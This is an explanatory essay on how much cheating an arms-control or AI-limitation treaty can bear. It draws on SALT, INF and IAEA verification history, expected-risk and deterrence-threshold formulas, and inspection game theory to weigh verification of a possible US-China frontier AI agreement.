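# Imperfect treaty compliance: how much cheating an agreement can bear, and how much of it must be caught

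## What treaty compliance, cheating and detection mean

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states may build, test or keep. They depend on states keeping their promises, often in places where other states cannot easily look, and critics have long objected that the other side will cheat without being caught. Proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same objection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than any human, lists among the common objections to its own draft agreement that countries "would simply cheat" by running secret projects. Sympathisers raise it too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined argument between a supporter and an opponent of a pause, the supporter readily grants that China might sign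 and then defect in secret. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was keeping to it.

The objection predicts that some party will break the agreement and that the others will not find out. Both predictions could be true of a particular treaty without showing that it is a bad idea, because that depends on the alternative. A government that rejects a treaty because others could cheat undetected may end up with no treaty rather than a better one, and then every party may do openly what a cheater would have done in secret. A world in which one country runs a small hidden programme could well be safer than one in which five countries run large open ones. It could also be more dangerous, if the honest countries have given up their own programmes and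 the cheater has not.

Analysts disagree about how well a treaty works when some parties cheat. Some hold that it lowers risk even if a few parties break it. Others argue that a moderate chance of exposure can deter cheating. Sceptics reply that an agreement that misses cheaters leaves the honest parties worse off than no agreement at all. In this debate, a *defector* is a party that breaks the agreement, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage. A *covert project* is a hidden AI development effort that breaks an agreement.

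### Compliance and effectiveness

*Compliance* means doing what a treaty requires, and a party may comply fully, partly or not at all. *Effectiveness* means how much a treaty lowers the danger it addresses, compared with having no treaty. Effectiveness is much harder to judge, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the treaty, while compliance can be judged by comparing a state's conduct with the treaty's text. This may be one reason why arguments about treaties so often turn into arguments about violations.

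A government can comply with a treaty and still undermine its purpose, or violate it without undermining its purpose. In SALT I, an interim agreement signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, among other things, not to start building new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both governments could multiply the warheads they aimed at each other without breaking it, and both did. Negotiators added limits on launchers for missiles with several warheads only in the next round of talks.

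The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the opposite case. It obliged the same two countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors checked on site. Many years later the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, Russia made accusations in return, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. If the American charge was correct, Russia was for some years violating a treaty that had already removed a whole class of missiles from both arsenals.

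Counting violations does not measure what a treaty is worth, because some violations, such as a late declaration or a miscounted storeroom, hardly affect the danger. A *significant violation* is large enough to change the balance of power or the level of danger. *Residual risk* is the danger that remains under a treaty because some cheating may go undetected or unanswered. Supporters of treaties can accept the objection that cheating leaves some residual risk, but they have to show that this risk is smaller than the risk without the treaty.

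### Collecting, judging, responding

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003) defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply. The handbook comes from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London centre that specialises in verification. In practice there are three steps: collecting information, judging whether the findings matter, and responding in time. Strictly speaking, the response is part of enforcement, and UNIDIR and VERTIC stress that verification is no substitute for enforcement. But it makes little sense to discuss the steps separately, because the time needed for a response sets the deadline for the first two.

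Information about compliance comes from the parties' own declarations, from inspectors who visit sites, and from instruments such as seismometers and cameras that run when no inspector is there. States also watch each other from outside with satellites and other intelligence tools, which diplomats call national technical means. How much these sources reveal depends on money and on how much intrusion the parties will accept. Intrusion is usually reciprocal, so a government that wants to inspect its rival's buildings has to open its own. Several incomplete sources together can reveal more than any of them does alone, an effect UNIDIR and VERTIC call synergy. A cheater might hide a building from satellites but would also have to account for the electricity, the purchases and the staff, and could not be sure what the sources would reveal together.

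The next step is judging the evidence, which is partly technical and partly political. Analysts must decide whether an odd signal has an innocent explanation. If it has none, governments must decide whether the breach is significant and whether to say so publicly. Arms control treaties have often set up joint commissions for such questions. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the INF Treaty, whose commission failed to settle the charges, that governments should raise doubts early and in private where they can, because a public accusation tends to become a fixed position.

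The response to a detected violation may be a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a matching build-up, or something more forceful. Detection does not guarantee that governments will do any of these things, as the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out in 1961 when he asked what follows detection. UNIDIR and VERTIC want monitoring to detect more dangerous violations with greater certainty, and to detect those that threaten national security early enough for the other parties to act. Ideally, it would pick up warning signs before any violation happened. Detection afterwards can still help the parties put together a response.

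### Time and error

*Detection probability* is the chance that the other parties find a given violation within a stated time. The stated time is essential. Take some invented figures. If monitoring has a 20 percent chance of exposing a covert project in any one year, and the years are independent of each other, then the chance of exposure over two years is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. Over five years it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. (Real years would not be independent. A project that has hidden well for three years is probably good at hiding.)

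The *response window* is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which no response can offset it. *Timely detection* means finding the violation early enough for the other parties to undo or offset its advantage. The window must therefore be long enough for them to find the violation, agree on what it is, and make their countermeasures work. Suppose the window is two years, governments need four months to agree on what they have seen, and their countermeasures take eight months to work. They must then find the violation within its first twelve months. With the figures above, the chance of that is 20 percent. A supporter of the treaty may quote 67 percent and a critic 20 percent for the same monitoring system.

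A *breakout* is a violation that succeeds before the other parties can respond. Better sensors make a breakout less likely, as do faster decisions and a longer time between the start of cheating and its success. A treaty can lengthen that time by keeping every party further from the dangerous capability to begin with.

Monitoring can also produce a *false alarm*, which is a signal of cheating by a party that is in fact complying. If a country keeps an AI agreement perfectly and has 100 large data centres, a monitoring method that wrongly flags one lawful site in twenty will flag about five of them. Inspectors can follow up and clear those sites, but this takes time and uses up some goodwill. They could also set the method to react only to stronger signals, which would produce fewer false alarms but make real cheating easier to miss. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn of a further danger when cheating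 is missed. In relatively rare cases, a violator may use the verification system itself to claim a "clean bill of health", so that an inspection that finds nothing leaves the other parties more confident than they should be.

### What an AI agreement would limit

Nuclear treaties count missiles, launchers and warheads. An AI agreement would have to count something else. Two proposals for slowing AI down are MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under MIRI's draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations over data, and one such process is called a training run. People could keep using today's AI applications.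 Verification is central to the draft because the parties do not trust each other.

Training runs are hard to see from outside, and research is harder still, since it can take place on a few computers and in people's heads. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan, using machines from a single Dutch company. Large numbers of chips also need big buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, which leave traces that a copied file does not. Proposals therefore usually start with finding out who holds large stocks of chips, and use those stocks as a proxy for what their owners could do with them.

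The total computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the developer uses, times the duration. A project with a tenth of the chips therefore needs about ten times as long for the same run. A cap on chips slows a forbidden run without making it impossible, which gives the parties trying to detect it more time. However, researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so a stock of chips that was harmless when the parties signed may not stay harmless. This is the main reason drafters want limits on research as well.

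Since chips differ in speed, a limit also needs a common unit. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. It performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. Conversion is harder when chips differ in more than speed. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under American licences, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent by arithmetic alone but is worth more on tasks limited by memory. Negotiators would have to settle on one measure, and each side would presumably prefer the one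 that favours its own chips.

Even after parties agree on a unit, they still have to word their promises so that someone can check them. An inspector cannot confirm "We will not train dangerous models." A claim such as "These chips, in these buildings, did not carry out a training run above this size between March and June" is closer to something an inspector could confirm. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, try to turn broad aims into concrete claims that parties could verify. They discuss three complementary approaches, which rely on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and they caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

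### Where things stand in December 2026

No agreement in force between the United States and China limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reviews both governments' official summaries of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September. The two countries decided to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to open a channel for communication about AI incidents. Lonergan points out that neither step would restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power, and that neither includes verification or enforcement. They are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation, and Lonergan does not count them as arms control. Both countries could comply fully without limiting the models they train.

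The plan for the November dialogue was to share methods for testing AI systems and to set up a direct alert line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That month President Trump met Xi again, in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

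The trip produced one new understanding. Bessent announced on November 20 that the two leaders had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This is at least a rule that a party could break. But it places no limit on chips, training or research, and neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

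AsiaOne reports that in the same week the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Such export controls limit computing power without a treaty, but they restrict only the rival of the country that imposes them, and China has strong reasons to work around them. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while trying to build its own chip industry.

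A mutual limit on AI is still a topic for commentators. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and brakes that the parties could enforce, since restraint is rational for each side only when it is confident enough that the other is also restrained. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the obstacle is instead China's refusal to accept any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of "throttling" as leverage for a mutual deal. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business includes tariff cuts and the trade truce.

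## The view that a partly broken treaty still lowers risk

Supporters of signing a treaty that some party may well break compare the average danger under the treaty with the danger of an open race, in which there is no treaty and every party does as it likes. To calculate the average, they estimate the danger if everyone complies, if someone cheats and the others catch it, and if someone cheats and the others miss it. They then weight each estimate by its likelihood and add them up. On this view, a violation counts against the treaty only to the extent that it raises the average.

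Let c be the chance that some party cheats, and d the chance that the others catch the cheating in time to respond. (A discovery that comes too late for any response counts here as a miss.) Let r be the chance, over a fixed period such as twenty years, of the catastrophe that the treaty exists to prevent. It needs three values: r_comply if every party complies, r_caught if a party cheats and the others catch it, and r_uncaught if they miss it. Then:

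Risk under the treaty = (1 − c) × r_comply + c × [d × r_caught + (1 − d) × r_uncaught]

The expression in square brackets is the average risk once someone has cheated.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an open race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. Full compliance with a treaty lowers the risk to 10 percent, since a treaty does not remove every danger. If a party cheats, the risk is 25 percent when the others catch the cheating and 50 percent when they miss it. Undetected cheating is riskier than the open race because the honest parties have held back and the cheater has not. There is a 30 percent chance that a party cheats and, if one does, a 50 percent chance that the others catch it.

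The outcome without cheating contributes 0.7 × 10, or 7 percentage points. Caught cheating contributes 0.3 × 0.5 × 25, or 3.75 points, and missed cheating contributes 0.3 × 0.5 × 50, or 7.5 points. The total risk is about 18 percent, less than half the risk of the race.

This result does not depend heavily on monitoring. If the other parties never catch a cheater, the total rises only to 22 percent, because most of the benefit comes from the 70 percent chance that nobody cheats. Even then, the treaty remains safer than the race until the chance of cheating passes 75 percent. Without monitoring, though, more parties might be tempted to cheat, so that chance would probably not stay at 30 percent. Only larger changes, or several at once, would reverse the result.

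| Change to the example | Risk under the treaty | Risk of the race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 40% |
| The others never catch cheating | 22% | 40% |
| They never catch it, and it always ends in catastrophe | 37% | 40% |
| Cheating is 60% likely, the chance of catching it is 10%, and missed cheating carries a 70% risk | 43% | 40% |
| The race carries a risk of only 15% | 18% | 15% |

In the original example, the average risk once someone has cheated is 37.5 percent, compared with 40 percent in the race, so the treaty would be safer even if cheating were certain. This holds as long as the chance of catching a cheater stays above 40 percent. Below that level, the general rule is that the treaty is safer only while c, the chance that someone cheats, is smaller than (r_race − r_comply) ÷ (r_cheat − r_comply), where r_race is the risk of the race, r_comply is the risk under full compliance,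 and r_cheat is the average risk once someone has cheated. The top of the fraction is how much full compliance lowers the risk compared with the race, and the bottom is how much cheating adds to it.

A critic may reject the treaty because they think cheating is likely, hard to catch and far more dangerous than a race. A critic who thinks the race is fairly safe will also reject it, whatever their view of cheating, and in public the two can sound alike. Allan Krass, an American physicist, wrote *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985) at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The book's conclusion says that arguments about verification very often stand in for deeper disagreements about military doctrine and whether arms control is a good idea. One of his examples is a proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration maintained that the ban could not be verified,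 while a press analysis found that many of the officials concerned opposed any such ban in principle.

The formula also averages the risk over everybody, but governments don't usually think that way. A treaty could lower the chance of a worldwide catastrophe and still raise the chance that one honest country ends up at the mercy of a cheating rival. That country's government would put its own figures into the formula, and its r_uncaught might be much higher than the world's.

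The risks and benefits are also hard to quantify. In *The politics of verification*, the third chapter of his book, Krass accepts that risk depends on both probability and consequence, and that analysts can calculate some of the probabilities. He doubts that anyone can measure the benefits, since most of them consist of reduced tension and a lower risk of war. In *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, Krass (1996) lists undetected cheating as a cost, along with lost secrets, complacency and expense, and he still finds no common unit for weighing these costs against the benefits.

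When the US Senate approved the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1992, it required the president to list Soviet violations of five arms agreements, list the acts of compliance, and compare the military significance of the two. David Hafemeister, who had worked on the request as a member of the Senate committee's staff, found the result disappointing. According to his *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005), the president's report spent eleven pages on violations, a little over two on compliance and just over one on the comparison. The comparison for the INF Treaty was a single sentence, to the effect that the treaty had on balance strengthened Western security. The formula is therefore best used to find out which estimate two people disagree about, since it cannot supply the estimate itself.

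### Cheating that succeeds later

In the formula, undetected cheating carries the same risk whether it succeeds in the second year or the fifteenth. But a cheater will usually be slower than a party racing openly, because it has to work with less equipment, buy through intermediaries and avoid conspicuous hiring. A treaty that fails to prevent a breakout may therefore still delay it by years.

Delay lowers risk if the danger shrinks in the meantime. Suppose that each year of delay takes three percentage points off the 50 percent risk posed by missed cheating, because the other parties use the time to build defences or learn how to handle the technology safely. Five years of delay lowers that risk to 35 percent. With no monitoring at all, the total risk then falls from 22 percent to 17.5 percent. Because 35 percent is lower than the risk of the race, the treaty is now the safer choice however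 likely cheating is.

The drafters of the INF Treaty relied on the passage of time in this way when they gave inspectors thirteen years. In ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), part of an American oral history of diplomacy, a member of the American side recalls that experts thought the missiles would be obsolescent by about then, so even continued secret production would be worth less. Paul Nitze, who had long negotiated on nuclear weapons for the United States, made a related point to the Senate. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press account of the hearing, quotes him as saying that the Soviet Union could keep a hidden force of military significance only "at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability". Without flight tests, Soviet commanders would gradually lose confidence in missiles they had never been able to fire.

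Hidden AI chips would age too, but a covert project might still grow more dangerous over time as algorithms improve. Delay is also worth little unless the honest parties use it to prepare. If they shut their laboratories, lose their experts and build no defences, they will face the same breakout a few years later and be less able to respond. The delay would still have some value to the people who live through those years.

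### Catching significant violations in time

If minor cheating barely raises the total risk, a monitoring system does not have to catch it. American governments made this an official standard during SALT, the talks with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons that began in 1969. In July of that year, Richard Nixon set out his terms in a secret letter to his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith. *Letter From President Nixon* accepts limits on American forces only if the United States can detect Soviet failure to keep the matching limits "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". Nixon did not expect complete assurance, but he wrote that "the margin of uncertainty must be reasonable" and reserved that judgement for himself. He also wanted persuasive public evidence of Soviet compliance and of any violation, so that he would not leave a later president with quarrels over whether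 the Soviet Union was cheating, but his successors had those quarrels for the next twenty years.

The United States settled on "adequate" as its standard for verification. According to Krass, Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT delegation. In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the American arms control agency. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" less ambiguous. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification was adequate if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond effectively.

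Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, defended the standard before the Senate in 1979 by arguing that a cheater would face what he called a double bind. Any cheating large enough to matter militarily would be visible early enough for the United States to act, while anything small enough to escape notice would hardly be worth the political risk. The argument assumed that big programmes are hard to hide, and that both sides' arsenals were already so large that only a big programme could shift the balance.

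Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University quantified the second assumption in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). A new strategic weapon has to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American intelligence had a fair to excellent chance of noticing each stage after research. Even if that chance were only 50 percent per stage, a secret programme would get through all four undetected with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. A major weapon also took at least ten years, which left time to respond. But the stages, like the years of a covert project, are not independent, so the true figure would probably be higher.

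A senator who disliked the word "adequate" told Brown that Mrs Brown might be suspicious if he came home and said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied, "I suppose it would depend upon the alternative offered." Krass observes that the alternative to adequate verification was no arms control at all.

The Reagan administration dropped "adequate" and brought back "effective". Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, promised to go beyond timely detection of real threats and to look for provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely. Krass thought the change of word was little more than a symbolic break with earlier presidents, and Nitze's later definition, which Brown could have accepted, tends to support him. Nitze told senators during the INF hearings that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond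 effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". The old word also survived in places. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, called the INF Treaty "adequately verifiable", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Opens Drive for Arms Pact Approval*.

Supporters of the INF Treaty did not claim that inspectors would find every missile. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, conceded that the Soviet Union could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons", but not an effective military force, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* makes the argument more fully. It says that only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and that the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. But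 it also says that a hidden missile is of little military use unless troops test it, train with it and maintain bases for it, and that the United States could detect all of those activities.

James Baker, secretary of state under the first President Bush, repeated Nitze's definition at the START hearings in 1992 and added that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk to American security. This brought him partly into line with people who had never accepted that small violations are harmless. Krass, borrowing a classification from the analyst G. C. Buchan, calls them the legalistic school. They argue that a party that tolerates minor cheating loses its credibility when it objects to major cheating, and that small violations may be tests of that credibility.

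Another school, which Buchan called metaphysical, held that the absence of evidence proved nothing. Its best-known maxim came from Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass points out that this is true of any country under any monitoring system, so it isn't evidence of cheating. Although inspectors can prove a violation, they can never prove that none exists.

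Krass sided with the standard Brown had defended, concluding in 1985 that the only workable test is whether a party can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately. A system that must catch every violation produces more false alarms and accusations, and eventually damages the treaty.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* disputes the record on which this conclusion rests. The conservative institute held that the Soviet Union had not been deterred and that its violations were often militarily significant, citing a new intercontinental missile, the SS-25, and missile-tracking radars. Hafemeister agrees that the missile broke an agreement and that one of the radars, at Krasnoyarsk, clearly violated the treaty limiting missile defences. But he denies that the radar would have helped significantly in shooting down American missiles. Both sides accept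 that the violations happened, so better monitoring cannot settle the argument. They disagree about what is significant, which depends on how much one thinks a small military advantage matters. Krass thought this was the debate the country should be having.

A government can also sign a treaty that fails the standard. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises that if effective verification is unattainable, it is best to say so, and that the United States can still go ahead if it judges the agreement to be in its interest. This fits the formula, in which d is only one of the inputs.

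### How inspectors put numbers on the standard

A standard based on significant violations must specify how large a violation is significant. In 1984, Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi proposed a figure for a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials for nuclear bombs. They suggested that monitoring would be adequate if it had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production that exceeded a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That averages one percent of the stockpile per year, which was about a tonne of plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Krass could hardly imagine that amount upsetting the strategic balance. Brown commented that a president who called such monitoring adequate would quite likely make the front page of the New York Times.

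The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is concerned with much smaller quantities, because it mostly inspects countries that have promised to have no nuclear weapons, and for such a country one bomb is significant. The agency has a separate measure for each part of the standard. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

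A *timeliness goal* is the period within which inspectors aim to detect the diversion of one such quantity. It depends on how much work the state would still have to do to make a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium, which would first need enriching. Even detection within a month may come too late for a response, because the agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days.

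The last measure is the detection probability the agency plans for, traditionally 90 percent where it wants high assurance and 20 percent where low assurance is enough. These figures do not come from a technical argument. Seismologists can calculate how likely a network of instruments is to detect a nuclear test of a given size, but they cannot calculate what probability is high enough. Krass contrasts experts who wanted 90 percent with others who thought 30 percent would already deter a violator.

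Inspectors rarely check everything, so they sample. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers, a state has emptied ten of them, and inspectors open twenty at random. The chance that all ten empty ones escape inspection is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 and so on for ten terms, which comes to a little under 10 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 90 percent chance of catching the state, although they open only a fifth of the containers. If the state has emptied only one container, the same inspection has a 20 percent chance of finding it, and inspectors would have to open ninety containers to raise that chance to 90 percent.

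The amount of inspection needed therefore depends heavily on the size of the smallest violation that matters. If each container holds a tenth of a significant quantity, the state has to empty ten to get enough for a bomb, and inspectors need to open twenty. If each holds a full significant quantity, the state has to empty only one, and inspectors need to open nearly all of them. The calculation assumes that inspectors choose containers at random and recognise an empty one. It also covers only declared containers, and sampling those reveals nothing about undeclared buildings.

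Arms control treaties between the nuclear powers have used samples too. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to ten inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, according to Deep Cuts, a commission of American, Russian and German experts. Each side learned much of the rest from satellites and thousands of notifications about the movement of weapons.

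### Why deeper cuts may need more inspection

Brown's double bind assumed large arsenals. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had already considered shrinking ones and concluded, in an argument that Krass dates to 1961, that the need for inspection would grow as disarmament went on. He did not oppose disarmament, and in the foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) he had warned that if the arms race went on accelerating, "our country will have less security, not more, with each passing year". In the formula's terms, he expected the risk of the race to keep rising.

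Wiesner assumed that two hostile powers would begin with a small cut. With thousands of weapons left on both sides, neither could gain much by hiding a few, so light inspection would be enough. After each further cut, the same hidden stock would matter more. Ten secret warheads are 0.2 percent of a lawful arsenal of 5,000 but 20 percent of an arsenal of 50. If the lawful number were zero, they might give their owner enormous power. Wiesner graphed this relationship in what analysts call the Wiesner curve. As the permitted number of weapons falls over time, the tolerable uncertainty falls and the amount of inspection needed rises. His process ended with a small deterrent force on each side, because total disarmament would have required an intolerable amount of inspection.

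The worked example shows the same effect. Suppose negotiators deepen the treaty, so that the risk under full compliance falls from 10 to 5 percent. Because the honest parties have given up more, missed cheating is more dangerous, and r_uncaught rises from 50 to 80 percent. If nothing else changes, the total risk rises slightly, from about 18 to about 19 percent. The deeper treaty is safer only if the chance of catching a cheater rises from 50 to at least 56 percent. If it rises to 70 percent, the total risk falls to about 16 percent.

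Krass thought Wiesner's curve was almost certainly invalid as a general description. If it were right, demands for verification should have eased between 1961 and 1985, when the two arsenals grew substantially, but they became more stringent. Krass also found it implausible that distrust would stay constant throughout disarmament, as Wiesner had assumed. States that had worked together through several rounds of disarmament would surely trust each other more, and without growing trust they would not get far. He expected the demand for verification to stay level at worst during real disarmament, and thought it might well fall.

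His objection is persuasive as a historical account of how much inspection governments ask for, but it is weaker against Wiesner's point about how much they need. As trust grows, cheating seems less likely, and perhaps is, but ten hidden warheads still equal a fifth of a permitted arsenal of fifty. An estimate of how many AI chips a country could hide also has to be compared with the number everyone else is still allowed to use.

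## The view that a moderate chance of being caught can deter cheating

The formula for a treaty's total risk treats the chance that some party cheats and the chance that the others catch it as separate inputs. But a government considering cheating will take into account how likely it is to be caught, so better monitoring should make cheating less likely as well as easier to catch. Some analysts think this deterrent effect is large even when monitoring is far too weak to catch most cheaters.

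The Heritage Foundation complained that American officials of the SALT years had justified looser standards partly by assuming that "the mere possibility of detection" deterred violations. Krass's experts disagreed over whether deterrence takes a 30 percent or a 90 percent chance of detection. The answer depends on how much a government would gain by cheating and how much it would lose if caught.

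### The deterrence threshold

Let C be what complying is worth to a government, T what cheating is worth if it succeeds, and P what cheating is worth if the others catch it in time. The units are arbitrary, since only the differences between the three values matter. As before, d is the chance that the others catch a cheater in time to respond. For a government that goes by the average outcome, cheating is worth (1 − d) × T + d × P. It stops paying once this average is no higher than C, which happens when:

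d ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − P)

The right-hand side is the *deterrence threshold*, the lowest detection probability at which cheating has no higher expected value than complying. The numerator is how much more successful cheating is worth than complying. The denominator is how much a cheater loses if the others catch it.

| Case | T | C | P | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |
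| Harsher penalty | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 22% |
| Far larger prize | 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Far larger prize, far harsher penalty | 10 | 2.5 | −14 | 31% |
| Compliance worth less | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 77% |

The experts who were content with 30 percent would be about right for a government with the starting values, and those who wanted 90 percent would be closer to right for one that expected an enormous prize. Only a very large penalty can make up for a large prize. To bring the threshold for a prize of 10 back to about 31 percent, the other parties would have to threaten a loss more than twice the gain, and the cheater would have to believe the threat. If they only asked a cheater to stop and let it keep its gains, P could be as high as C, and then only certain detection would deter cheating.

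The last row matters for AI because a country that expects an agreement to keep it in second place permanently will put a low value on complying. Salib describes China's view of a deal to slow AI this way. Better terms for that country would raise C and might deter cheating as much as better sensors would.

In the earlier example of a two-year response window, a covert project faced only a 20 percent chance of exposure in time, because the response took twelve months. With an instant response, the chance would be 36 percent, just above the 32 percent threshold. Faster decisions can therefore deter cheating as effectively as better detection.

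For some violations, even quite light checks raise the chance of detection above the threshold. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with an added processor that could prove to other countries what the chip has been doing. A factory might secretly produce chips with a compromised processor, so they suggest testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. If the test reveals tampering, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of detecting at least one chip in a batch of 1,000 compromised ones (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That is nearly twice the threshold for the starting values, although still too low for a prize of 10. The chance for a batch of 100 would be only 10 percent, so a patient cheater would prefer small batches.

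The deterrent is a government's own estimate of d, so monitoring that it doesn't know about doesn't affect its decision. Monitoring that it can predict may have little effect, since it can cheat when and where nobody is looking. Mathematicians began working on this problem in the early 1960s.

### Inspection games

Statisticians already knew how to judge a large batch from a small sample, but they could usually assume that nobody had arranged the batch to mislead them. That is a poor assumption about a government with something to hide. Melvin Dresher of RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, treated inspection as a game between two opponents in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). The inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or, under a nuclear test ban, tremors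 that could be underground explosions.

The game lasts a number of periods, and the inspector has fewer inspections than periods. In each period the inspector decides whether to inspect, and the other country decides whether to violate the treaty, which it can do only once. The country sees every inspection and knows how many remain. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, recasts the players as a customs inspector and a smuggler.

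The simplest nontrivial case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose the country gains 1 from a violation that escapes inspection, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. If the inspector always inspects in the same period, a country that has worked this out can safely violate in the other, so the inspector must choose the period at random.

The inspector does best by inspecting in the first period one time in three. A country that violates at once then succeeds two times in three and fails one time in three, for an average gain of 1/3. A country that waits can violate safely only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which happens one time in three, so its average gain is also 1/3. The country has to randomise too, because an inspector who knew that it would violate in the first period would inspect then.

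Dresher's game was zero-sum, so one side won whatever the other lost. Michael Maschler dropped this assumption because both sides usually lose when an inspector catches a violation. For the inspector, a caught violation means the treaty failed to prevent it. Suppose the inspector loses 1 when it misses a violation and 1/2 when it catches one. If both sides choose in secret, the inspector still inspects in the first period one time in three, but the country now violates in that period two times in three. Over both periods, the chance that it attempts a violation is 78 percent.

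Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce the odds of an inspection in advance. Once the country knows that the chance of inspection in the first period is one in three, or very slightly more, it gains nothing by violating while the inspector still has an inspection left. It complies in the first period, and violates in the second only if the inspection has been used. The chance of a violation falls from 78 to 33 percent, although the inspector's odds have hardly changed. Maschler argued that only the inspector could use this advantage, because the other country has promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word.

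von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended these results to a country that may violate several times. If the penalty for each violation is in proportion to its gain, the best odds of inspection do not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This is convenient, since an inspector has no way of knowing how many those are.

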